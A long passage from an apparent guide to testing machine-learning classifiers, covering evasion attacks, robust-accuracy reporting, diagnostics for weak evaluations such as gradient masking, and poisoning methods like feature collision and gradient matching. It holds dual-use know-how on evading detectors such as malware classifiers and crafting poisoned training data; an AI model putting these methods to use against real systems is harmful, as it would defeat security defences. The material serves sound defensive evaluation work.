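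A minimum-distance attack searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each input, so a tester can compute robust accuracy at every ε from one run. Suppose the smallest changes it finds for five correctly classified inputs are 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.27 and 0.40. Robust accuracy on these five is 80% at ε = 0.1, 40% at ε = 0.25 and 20% at ε = 0.3. The attack may have missed smaller changes.

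An attacker may also prefer one change that works on many inputs. According to NIST, researchers have computed "universal" perturbations that cause errors when added to most images. The attacker does the heavy computation once and reuses the result.

### Attacks that use only the model's replies

A black-box attacker cannot compute the gradient directly, but he can estimate it if the system returns confidence scores. In the hand example, he submits the item and gets 0.80. He raises x₁ by 0.01 and gets 0.82, so the slope in that direction is 2. He raises x₂ by 0.01 instead and gets 0.79, so that slope is −1. After three queries, he has estimated the whole gradient and can take a PGD step.

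Estimating the gradient one feature at a time doesn't scale well. A CIFAR-10 image would need 3,073 queries for each step, or more than 300,000 for 100 steps. Practical score-based attacks use fewer queries. Some change many features at once in random directions and estimate the gradient from the resulting scores. Others skip the gradient and keep any random change that lowers the score of the correct class.

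Decision-based attacks need only the model's output label. The Boundary Attack, the earliest of them, starts from an input that the model already gets wrong, however different it is from the original, and moves it towards the original while keeping the wrong answer. In the hand example, the attacker might start at (0.1, 0.4), which the classifier calls harmless. A binary search between there and the original at (0.6, 0.4) finds the boundary at x₁ = 0.2 after about nine queries, but the L∞ change of 0.4 exceeds his budget. He then moves along the boundary to reduce the change. It is 0.35 at (0.25, 0.5), 0.3 at (0.3, 0.6), and about 0.267, the critical value found earlier, near (0.33, 0.67). The Boundary Attack proposes random moves and rejects those that fail. A later method, HopSkipJump, uses the labels to estimate which way the boundary faces, so it needs fewer queries.

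NIST says that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. It doesn't tie the figure to a particular model or ε, so it is best read as an order of magnitude. The malware detector in the previous section shows its customers only labels, and its threat model allows 1,000 queries per program, so a decision-based attack is the natural choice. Testing 300 programs could take 300,000 queries. The company can easily run that many on its own copy of the detector, but the simulated attacker's ten accounts can submit only 1,000 files a month in total. At that rate, he could run the full search on about one program a month, and testing all 300 would take him 25 years.

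A transfer attack avoids most of the queries. The attacker trains a surrogate model, runs a white-box attack on it and submits the result to the target system. If he trains the surrogate on his own data, he may need just one query per input. Some researchers have instead trained the surrogate on the target's outputs, which requires queries at the start but not for each later attack. NIST describes how researchers evaded Proofpoint's commercial email protection by training a surrogate and using what they learned from it.

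A change computed for one model can fool another when the two models' gradients have the same signs. In the hand example, suppose the attacker's surrogate has the score 1.8x₁ − 1.1x₂. Its weights are wrong but have the right signs, so he still lowers x₁ and raises x₂ when he follows its gradient. If he uses his full budget of 0.3, he arrives at (0.3, 0.7) and gets past the real classifier. As with the toy filter's surrogate, he needs some margin, because if he stops as soon as he has fooled the surrogate, the real score is still about 0.14. A surrogate with the score 1.8x₁ + 0.2x₂ would be much less useful. Following its gradient, he would lower both features, and the real score would fall only to 0.5.

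Attacks also seem to transfer between larger models. Models trained for the same task often learn similar decision boundaries, according to several papers that NIST cites, and universal perturbations computed on one network architecture also work on others. NIST also mentions a finding that transfer depends mainly on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence that the target is robust, since the surrogate may have been a poor match.

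### What to report

The tester should report the distance measure, the clean accuracy, and the robust accuracy at several values of ε. A single value can make a model look more or less robust than it is. Hummel and colleagues' network looks almost unaffected at 0.02 and useless at 0.30, and only the values in between show how quickly its accuracy falls. The tester should also name the attacks and their settings. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, lists clean accuracy beside accuracy under FGSM, PGD with 20 steps, PGD with 100 steps, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack. For a black-box attack, the tester should give the query limit and the number of queries used in successful attempts.

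When a test includes several attacks, an input counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate this in *RobustBench* on 50 CIFAR-10 images with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The model classified 46 of the images correctly before any attack. The first of two attacks from AutoAttack succeeded on 19 of those, and the second, which ran only on the remaining 27, succeeded on one more. Robust accuracy was therefore 26/50, or 52%. The attack success rate was 20/46, or about 43%, because it excludes the four images the model already got wrong, which there was no reason to attack. Ordinary PGD on the same images had given a robust accuracy of 58%.

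The number of inputs also affects how precise the result is. The leaderboard lists this model's robust accuracy as 59.53%, not 52%. With only 50 images, chance alone can move the result by about 14 percentage points either way. The margin is about 3 points with 1,000 images and about 1 point with 10,000.

### The scores of the best models

RobustBench's public ranking gives a rough idea of the robust accuracy achievable under a fixed budget. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms that the ranking still relies on AutoAttack. The table's figures for CIFAR-10 under L∞ and for CIFAR-100 come from RobustBench, and the rest come from Croce and colleagues. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000 classes.

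| Images | Distance and ε | Leader's clean accuracy | Leader's robust accuracy | Undefended model: clean | Undefended model: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | not listed | not listed |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 76.52% | 0.00% |

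The undefended models get every attacked image wrong. The top-ranked models do far better, mostly through adversarial training (training on attacked inputs). Even so, the best CIFAR-10 model loses about 20 percentage points of accuracy to changes of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255.

These rankings have changed little recently. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. The list is also incomplete. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) claims 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under L∞ for a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. No RobustBench entry comes close to that, but the figure comes from the model's developers.

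Sources also differ on which model leads on CIFAR-10. Bunzel uses only AutoAttack results and puts MeanSparse first, at 75.28%. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has produced, and it puts MeanSparse second because another attack brought it down to 73.10%. RobustBench's method is more informative, since an attacker can use whichever attack works best.

The undefended models in the table are fairly old designs, which makes the loss of clean accuracy from robustness look small. Compared with them, the CIFAR-10 leader under L∞ loses only 1.1 points, and the ImageNet leader gains 2.1. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with the best undefended ones, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet. The two leaders fall about 6 and 12 points short of those, though some of this gap comes from differences in design and not from the defence. When Bunzel compared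 models of the same or similar design, the average gap under L∞ was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Every ImageNet model had an exact match. On CIFAR-10, he had to use a related design for 55 of the 96 models he could match, but the average for the exact matches alone was close, at 7.9 points. He proposes that robustness papers also report the clean accuracy of an undefended model. This seems sensible, and a company testing its own system can usually supply that figure easily.

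A high rank is also weak evidence of robustness to changes outside the stated budget. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The undefended model classified 74.4% correctly, while the three models with good L∞ scores classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog may be unrepresentative, since Croce and colleagues also found that adversarial training helps on average across the full set of distortions.

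### What a test costs

Most of the computation in a white-box attack goes into gradients. An attack on 1,000 inputs with 100 steps each needs 100,000 gradient computations. Training computes roughly one gradient for each example in each pass over the data, so with a training set of 50,000 images, the attack takes about as much computation as two passes. If the developers trained the model for 100 passes, the test adds about 2% to the computation already used for training.

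The compute required grows with the number of settings. Five random starts at each of six values of ε would multiply it by 30, to the equivalent of 60 passes. The tester can save much of this by working upwards from the smallest ε. A change that fools the model within a small budget also fits within every larger one, so each new value needs testing only on the inputs that the model still gets right.

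For a model that trains quickly, testing can take more computation than training. Hummel and colleagues trained their digit classifier with two passes over 60,000 images. They then ran 20 PGD steps on each of 10,000 test images at six nonzero values of ε. This required 1.2 million gradient computations, equivalent to 20 passes over the training images.

Query attacks need less access but often more computing. Using 1,000 queries for each of 1,000 inputs means running the model a million times. Each run takes about a third of the computation needed for a gradient, so the total is equivalent to nearly seven training passes over 50,000 images. This is still a small job on the tester's own machines, but it takes about 28 hours against a remote service that handles ten queries a second.

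## Checking that an evasion test was strong enough

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that survived the attacks a tester ran, so it is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack. At one budget, Hummel and colleagues' digit classifier looked nearly twice as accurate under FGSM as under PGD, and the FGSM result alone gave no sign of the gap. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack shows that a defence can be bypassed, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. No test of this kind can show that, but a tester can rule out the common reasons why an attack fails on a weak model.

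### Hidden gradients

If a defence makes the gradient useless, PGD fails, even though inputs that fool the model still exist nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking.

The classifier from the previous section labels an item malicious when 2x₁ − x₂ is above zero. If its owner adds a defence that rounds each feature to one decimal place, a tiny change to x₁ disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point at (0.6, 0.4). The item therefore appears unable to evade the classifier, even though changing it to (0.3, 0.7) still gives a score of −0.1 and gets it through.

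Athalye and colleagues get around such defences with a method they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The simulator runs the model with the rounding in place, but computes the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. In the example, the gradient is (2, −1) again and three steps of 0.1 reach (0.3, 0.7). The gradient is slightly wrong but good enough, because rounding barely changes the input.

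"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examines nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) whose developers claimed white-box robustness without mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a term for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. The paper's attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partly, under the threat models the developers had chosen. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

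One of the seven was thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it reportedly kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L∞ perturbations of up to 0.031. BPDA reduced that to 30%. Adversarial training alone keeps 47%, so adding the encoding made the model less robust, probably because the developers trained it on examples from an attack that was too weak.

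Gradients can also shrink toward zero over a long chain of calculations. PixelDefend, another of the seven, uses a generative model to clean up each image before classifying it. Its developers reported 46% accuracy and dismissed an attack on the whole system as impractical. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid computing gradients through that chain and reduced accuracy to 9%.

### Unaveraged randomness

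Some defences change the input or the network at random each time the model runs. The gradient then differs from run to run, so a single sample may point the wrong way. Expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging the gradient over many runs at every step.

Suppose the true slope for one pixel is 1, and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single sample has the wrong sign about 37% of the time. The average of 25 samples has a standard deviation of 0.6, so it has the wrong sign about 5% of the time.

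One of the ICLR defences randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers' strongest attack reduced its accuracy to 32.8%, and they thought attacking a larger range of random choices would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce its accuracy to zero.

Restarting the attack many times is a poor substitute for averaging gradients over a defense's randomness, because every attempt still follows unreliable gradients. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found this problem in the evaluation of ME-Net, a defense that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, they averaged each gradient over 40 random deletions, which lowered ME-Net's accuracy under attack from 35% to 15%.

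### Too few steps and a poor step size

Sometimes an attack fails because it stops too early, even though the defence hides nothing. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined a group of networks trained to make different predictions, so that a single change to an image would be less likely to fool them all. The developers reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against PGD with ten steps of ε/10 and an L∞ budget of ε = 0.01. The table shows the results as Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack, with each row adding to the one above.

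| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the surviving images | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

The original settings were flawed because they let PGD move each pixel across at most half of its allowed range. That range is 2ε wide, and PGD started at a random point in it and took ten steps of ε/10. This may explain why a version of PGD that starts from the unaltered image did better than PGD itself in the published results, an oddity that Tramèr and colleagues noticed.

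Adding steps beyond 250 did not help the attack, although the model still had 10% accuracy to lose. An attack that starts from an image the model already gets wrong, as the Boundary Attack does, found most of the remaining weaknesses.

### A poor loss function

An attack can also fail because it maximises the wrong quantity. The usual loss depends on the probability of the correct class, which the model computes from raw class scores called logits. In one defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied, the highest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, which gives the other classes probabilities of around 10⁻⁸⁷. These are too small to store at the usual precision, so the computer rounds them to zero and the gradient becomes zero too. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the loss with one that moves the network's internal features directly towards those of a chosen wrong class. Accuracy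 on CIFAR-10 fell from 24% to under 0.5%.

Even when a loss has a useful gradient, optimising it may not produce an input that evades the defence. Another defence has a detector for each class, and accepts an input only if the detector for the predicted class approves it. The developers' attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest detector score among the wrong classes, even if the classifier had predicted a different class. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn, optimising the input so that the classifier would predict that class and its detector would approve it, and kept the best result. This cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

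### Attacks that leave out the defence

Testers sometimes remove a component that is awkward to attack, prepare the altered inputs on the remaining model, and then try them on the full system. This is a transfer attack, with the undefended model as a surrogate. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) reran such a test on a defence that compresses images in JPEG format before classifying them. Accuracy was 74% under the original attack, but fell to 1% under an attack that used BPDA to include the compression.

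An evasion test can include the defence and still be too weak. Mixup Inference blends each input with other images and averages the model's answers over the blends. Its developers attacked it by averaging several separately computed perturbations, which left about 57% accuracy. But an average of failed perturbations is unlikely to be much better than any one of them. Tramèr and colleagues computed the gradient through the blending at every step and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same model scores without the defence.

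### What an adaptive attack changes

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, using everything the attacker knows about it and restricted only by the threat model. The attacker may change the loss, the parts of the system that the gradient passes through, the search method or the starting point, and sometimes has to change what to look for.

The detector "The Odds are Odd" adds random noise to each input and rejects the input if the logits shift suspiciously. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that it catches PGD inputs because the model is unusually confident on them, and Carlini-Wagner inputs because they are so close to the decision boundary that noise easily changes the answer. They therefore chose a normal image from another class and altered the input until its logits matched that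 image's. The simpler version of the detector caught 17% of these inputs, and the more elaborate version caught 10%. After they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked this defence and twelve others from leading machine-learning conferences, and all thirteen performed substantially worse than claimed. By then, developers knew to use adaptive attacks, and the share of defences tested with them had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried. They chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. Some of the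 models kept part of their robustness.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. Pintor and colleagues' results support this. The team ran APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with two losses, the usual cross-entropy and DLR, which compares logits directly. AutoAttack includes versions of APGD with both losses. The last column gives robust accuracy after Pintor and colleagues repaired the original developers' attack by hand.

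| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation (produces extreme logits) | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Detector from "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| k-Winners Take All (keeps only the largest signals in each layer) | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| JPEG compression | 51% | 70% | 1% |

Neither loss is reliably better. Running both would have been enough for the first two defences but not the others. A toolkit can try many combinations of losses and settings, but a person still has to work out which part of a new defence is blocking the attack and what to replace it with.

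The repaired attacks weren't always the strongest possible either. For k-Winners Take All, Pintor and colleagues averaged gradients from 2,000 random points around the input. Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 points at each of 100 steps, and cut the accuracy of models of this design to 0.16% or lower. Their attack needs two million gradients per image, so a tester with limited compute could easily stop too soon.

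### Differences between implementations

Even a well-chosen attack can be weak as implemented in a particular library. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six libraries, including ART, Foolbox and CleverHans, and from the attacks' inventors. It tested all 102 on five CIFAR-10 models and a smaller selection on four ImageNet models. Each attack could use up to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both ordinary runs and gradient computations. Without such a cap, an attack can look better just because it uses more passes.

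AttackBench scores each implementation by how close it comes to the best result that any of them found. For each image, it records the smallest successful change from each attack, and the smallest of all becomes the benchmark. It then plots robust accuracy against ε and compares the areas under the curves:

optimality = (C · ε₀ − A) / (C · ε₀ − A*)

C is the clean accuracy, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the combined attacks break every image. A is the area under the scored attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the same area for the combined attacks. An attack that always matches the best result scores 1, and one that breaks no images within ε₀ scores 0.

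In the previous section, the smallest changes an attack found for five inputs were 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.27 and 0.40. Suppose the best changes found by any attack are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30. Then ε₀ is 0.30, and C is 1 because the model classifies all five inputs correctly. Each area equals the average of the changes, with anything above 0.30 counted as 0.30. The area is 0.188 for the attack and 0.16 for the best changes, so the optimality is (0.30 − 0.188) / (0.30 − 0.16) = 0.8. AttackBench averages this score over the models to rank the attacks.

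The score is relative to known attacks. If all of them miss the same weakness, they can all score well.

The most striking gap was for APGD on CIFAR-10 under the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes to all features. The inventors' code scored 90.9%, while ART's scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced this to ART's default of starting the attack from five random points instead of the original's one, so it used up its allowance before it had tried the smaller budgets. A larger allowance would probably narrow the gap. The gap was smaller under L∞, at 97.5% against 77.5%.

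A library's version of an attack can also outperform the original code. On ImageNet under L∞, AdvLib's version of APGD scored 97%, while the inventors' code scored 39.1%. AdvLib used the DLR loss by default, and the inventors' code used cross-entropy.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a short follow-up to AttackBench, advises practitioners to audit an attack implementation before relying on it. Practitioners can do this by running the attack on an undefended model of the same type, where it should succeed almost every time, and by comparing it with a second library's version. AttackBench covers only gradient-based attacks on image classifiers, so its ranking may not apply to a malware detector.

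Pintor and colleagues found a simpler fault in the PGD code of ART, Foolbox, CleverHans and Torchattacks, which all returned the last point of the search even when an earlier one had fooled the model. The one-feature classifier from the previous section, with the score 20(x − 0.45)² − 0.1, shows the effect. From 0.6, a step of 0.12 leads to 0.48, where the score is −0.08 and the attack has succeeded. The next step leads to 0.36, where the score is 0.06 and the model classifies the input correctly again. PGD then alternates between these two points. After 20 steps it is at 0.36, so the program reports a failure. Saving the best point found so far fixes this.

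### A checklist of diagnostics

Most of these faults leave signs in the results. The checks below combine five warning signs from Athalye and colleagues with six indicators from Pintor and colleagues.

| Check | Sound test | Sign of trouble | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the gradient on a few inputs | Usable values | Zeros or errors | BPDA; a loss based on logits |
| Measure the loss at 100 points very close to the input | Average change below 10% | 10% or more | Average the gradients |
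| Look at every point in the search | No success discarded | An earlier point fooled the model but the last didn't | Save the best point |
| Look at the last 10 steps | Under 1% of the total improvement in the loss | 1% or more | More steps; another step size |
| Compare the surrogate with the full system | Success on both | Success on the surrogate only | Include the whole defence |
| Remove the limit on ε | Robust accuracy of zero | Some inputs survive | Change the loss |
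| Raise ε gradually | Accuracy keeps falling | It levels off above zero | Change the loss or the attack |
| Compare one step with many | Many steps do better | One step does better | Adjust the step size; check the gradients |
| Compare black-box with white-box attacks | White-box does at least as well | Black-box does better | Look for masked gradients |
| Try 100,000 random changes within ε | Nothing that the gradient attack missed | New successes | Look for masked gradients |

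Pintor and colleagues recommend running the first two checks on about ten inputs before the main run, since a full attack with useless gradients wastes computing time. The next three checks use the results of the main run, and the tester can repeat the attack on just the affected inputs.

As an example of the check on the last ten steps, suppose an attack improves its loss by 1.5 in total and by 0.1 in those steps. The last ten steps then account for 6.7% of the improvement, so the attack was still making progress when it stopped. After Tramèr and colleagues attacked the defence that uses one detector per class, they doubled the number of steps to 200 and used ten random starts. Accuracy fell by only one more point, and a tester should hope to see a similarly small drop.

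Robust accuracy has to reach zero at a large enough ε because the attacker can then replace the input with anything. For images with pixel values from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same plain grey. The model then gives the same answer for all of them, which is right for at most a tenth of the images if there are ten equally common classes. One defence in Tramèr and colleagues' study still had nearly 40% accuracy at that budget. Its developers took the drop in accuracy at larger ε as evidence of robustness, but accuracy should have dropped much further. A better attack cut the accuracy at ε = 0.031 from 57% to under 5%.

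This check needs care with the malware detector from earlier sections. The attacker can add bytes but can't remove the malicious code, so some programs might stay detectable however many he adds. The threat model also limits him to 1,000 queries. A test at that limit is still valid if 10,000 queries would let more programs through, but the company should know how much its result depends on the limit.

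Pintor and colleagues tried their indicators on seven defences, using 100 test inputs for each. Every original evaluation triggered at least one indicator, while two evaluations that they considered sound triggered none. They also checked six published robust models with APGD. For each model, the attack failed on at least two of ten inputs even with no limit on ε, so they call these evaluations unreliable. That seems a fair warning, but they didn't break the models, so the result doesn't show how far the accuracies would fall under a stronger attack.

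Passing the checks is weaker evidence than failing them. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of Athalye and colleagues' five signs. On images from 100 ImageNet classes, the noise seemed to raise accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged each gradient over 25 runs, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the noise. They recommend adding this averaging, known as EOT, to the checklist, but warn that even this may not catch every case. Athalye and colleagues had written that their list might be incomplete, but other researchers treated passing it as proof.

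### Scoring several attacks together

Different attacks find different weaknesses, so a tester should run several and combine the results input by input, as in the RobustBench example. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 inputs correctly before any attack. Attack A makes the model misclassify 400 of them, attack B makes it misclassify 350, and 230 inputs are in both groups.

| Result | Inputs |
|---|---|
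| Broken by A only | 170 |
| Broken by B only | 120 |
| Broken by both | 230 |
| Broken by neither | 480 |

Together the attacks break 400 + 350 − 230 = 520 inputs, so 48% survive. Reporting only the stronger attack would give 60%. Athalye and colleagues recommend this scoring, which takes the best attack for each input before averaging over the inputs. If the 1,000 inputs came from a test set of 1,050, the robust accuracy is 480/1,050, or 45.7%.

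To do this, the tester needs the result for each input. From the two totals alone, the number of survivors could be anywhere from 250, if the attacks never break the same input, to 600, if A also breaks every input that B breaks. A second attack that closely resembles the first adds little. If B had been a minor variant of A and 340 of its 350 successes were on inputs A also broke, the number of broken inputs would have risen only from 400 to 410.

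If a model is randomised, the tester should also choose the altered input first and then test it on fresh runs. Otherwise, errors the model would have made anyway may be counted as successful attacks. Tramèr and colleagues studied a randomised model that misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. At 5%, an image submitted 20 times has a 64% chance of being misclassified at least once. Athalye and colleagues applied a strict version of this test to the defence that resizes images, counting an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten, and still reduced its accuracy to zero. A real attacker who can resubmit the same input without limit may need only one error, however, so the tester should specify in the threat model whether a single error counts as a success or the input must fool the model consistently.

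## Running a poisoning simulation

To find the effect of each change to the poison, the tester has to retrain the model or estimate the result. An exact search therefore takes far too much computation for most models, so testers use shortcuts.

### A search with training inside it

The simulated attacker adds poison data P to clean training data D. Training on both produces the parameters

w(P) = the w that minimises L(D ∪ P, w)

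where L is the loss. An attacker who wants the model to fail in general chooses the poison by solving a second problem:

maximise L(V, w(P)) over all allowed P

V is a set of clean validation examples, and P must stay within the poison budget and any limits on what its examples may look like. Researchers call this a bilevel problem because one optimisation, the training, sits inside another. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice et al., 2017) also gives a version for an attacker who wants particular errors. The attacker relabels examples in V with the answers he wants and minimises the loss on V. He can keep the true labels on the other examples, so minimising the loss also favours poison that leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged.

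The attack can be solved exactly for the toy filter from the first section, which has benign items at 1, 2 and 3, malicious items at 7, 8 and 9, and a threshold halfway between the two averages. The attacker wants an item at 6 to pass, and adds k items with score s and the label "benign". The benign average becomes (6 + ks)/(3 + k), so the item passes if s is at least 4 + 6/k. The filter must still block the original malicious item at 7, because letting it through would reveal the attack, so s must also be below 6 + 12/k. Two poisoned items therefore work at any score from 7 to just under 12, and three work from 6 to just under 10. A single item has to score at least 10.

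This is possible because the trained filter can be calculated with a formula. A neural network reaches its parameters through thousands of small steps, and no formula predicts their final values. A tester could slightly change each number in a poisoned image in turn, retraining each time to see the effect, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If one training run took four GPU-hours (hours of work on one graphics processor), working out a single adjustment to one image would take more than 12,000 GPU-hours.

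For simple models, researchers avoid this by calculating how the trained solution shifts when one training point changes. Muñoz-González and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks with back-gradient optimisation, which computes the gradient by tracing the training steps backwards without storing them all. A later method, MetaPoison, simulates only a few training steps ahead. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimates that MetaPoison still needs roughly 8,900 passes over the training data to produce one set of poison.

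Other simulators replace the nested problem with a rule that tends to produce effective poison. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, treats all such methods as approximations to that problem. They can be good enough in simple cases. *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021), for example, describes settings where a rule that takes little compute is effective against linear classifiers. But such a rule can miss more damaging poison, so the harm it causes is a lower bound on the harm an attacker with the same budget could do.

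Four designs cover most simulations. The table lists two versions of the clean-label design separately because they need different knowledge.

| Design | Control of labels | Knowledge of the model | Needed when the model is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Yes | None | Nothing |
| Optimised availability attack | Usually | Learning algorithm and training data, or substitutes for them | Nothing |
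| Clean-label, by feature collision | No | The network that extracts features, with its parameters | The target input, unaltered |
| Clean-label, by gradient matching | No | Architecture | The target input, unaltered |
| Backdoor with a visible trigger | Yes | None, if the attacker only supplies data | An input with the trigger on it |

### Label flipping

The simulator picks some training examples, usually at random, and replaces their labels with wrong ones. It leaves the inputs alone, so this is the easiest poisoning test to set up. Vassilev and colleagues warn that an attacker may need a large share of the training data to do serious damage this way. Choosing the examples carefully increases the effect of each wrong label. In the toy filter, relabelling the malicious item at 7 as benign raises the threshold from 5 to 5.875, while relabelling the item at 9 raises it only to 5.625.

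Some attackers cannot label training data themselves but can submit examples that the owner is likely to label wrongly. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) sets up a test of this with malware altered to evade detection. A separate classifier labels the altered files before they enter the training data, and τ is the share that it wrongly labels benign. At τ = 0, the files amount to adversarial training, which may make the detector stronger. With 1,000 files and τ = 0.3, the training data gains 300 harmful examples and 700 potentially useful ones, so the tester can't assume that more submissions mean more damage.

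### Optimised availability attacks

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a classifier whose boundary leaves the widest possible margin between two classes. Their program copied an example from one class and gave it the other class's label. It then retrained the classifier, computed how moving the copied example would change the validation loss, and moved it a small step in the direction that increased the loss most. It repeated the retraining and moving until further steps barely increased the loss.

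They trained on 100 images of two handwritten digits, such as 7s and 1s. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The search started from an ordinary image with a flipped label, which did much less damage, so most of the increase came from the optimisation. A 7 labelled "1" gradually came to look more like a 1, which would also make the label less suspicious. However, one example has unusual influence among so few training images, and the results varied considerably between runs.

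This attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data. Muñoz-González and colleagues also describe gray-box attackers, who know only one of the two. To simulate them, the tester computes the poison on a surrogate, then adds it to the real training data.

### Clean-label targeted attacks

An attacker who controls labels and wants one particular input misclassified can submit copies of it with the wrong label. Without control of the labels, the attacker needs training examples that look correctly labelled to a person but still change the model's answer on that input.

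Feature collision, from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, exploits the difference between how an image looks and how a network represents it. The attacker picks a target t and an ordinary base image b from the class he wants the target to end up in. He then computes the poison:

p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

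Here f(x) is the list of features that the network computes just before its final layer. The first term pulls the poison's features towards the target's, the second keeps the poison looking like the base image, and β sets the balance. Suppose an image has two numbers and the network computes one feature, 10x₁ + 0.1x₂. The base is (0.2, 0.2) and the target is (0.25, 0.9), so their features are 2.02 and 2.59. Raising the base's first number to 0.257 gives it the target's feature without changing the second number, where the two images differ most. A person labels the poison as the base class. When the final layer learns that label, its boundary shifts to put the poison in the base class, and the target falls on the same side because it has the same feature.

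Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network that distinguished dogs from fish. They kept its feature extractor fixed and retrained only the final layer on 1,800 clean images and one poisoned image. They repeated the attack with each of 1,099 test images as the target, and it succeeded every time. Clean accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. They point out that the setup favoured the attacker. The final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example, including the poison.

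When researchers retrained all the layers of a network, it learned to move the poison's features back among those of the base class, while the target's features stayed where they were. They recovered some of the effect by blending a faint copy of the target into about 50 poisoned images, which succeeded up to 60% of the time. Simulating feature collision is therefore most informative for an owner who retrains only the final layer of a public network.

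Gradient matching works when the owner trains the whole network from scratch. If the attacker could add the target with the wrong label, each training step would move the parameters in a direction that makes the wrong answer more likely. Geiping and colleagues compute that direction on a clean, already trained model, then alter images from the wrong class until their combined gradient points the same way. They minimise

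1 − (g_target · g_poison) / (‖g_target‖ ‖g_poison‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If the target's gradient is (3, 4) and the poison's is (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 and the quantity to minimise is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. A poison gradient of (0.4, 0.3) gives the same result, because the cosine depends only on the gradients' directions. The program runs 250 steps from each of eight random starting points, keeps every pixel within ε of its original value, and returns the best set of poisoned images.

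On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned and pixel changes of at most 16 levels out of 255, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison and about 1% for feature collision. For ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would have needed over 500 GPU-days to compute the poison, while gradient matching took under four GPU-hours.

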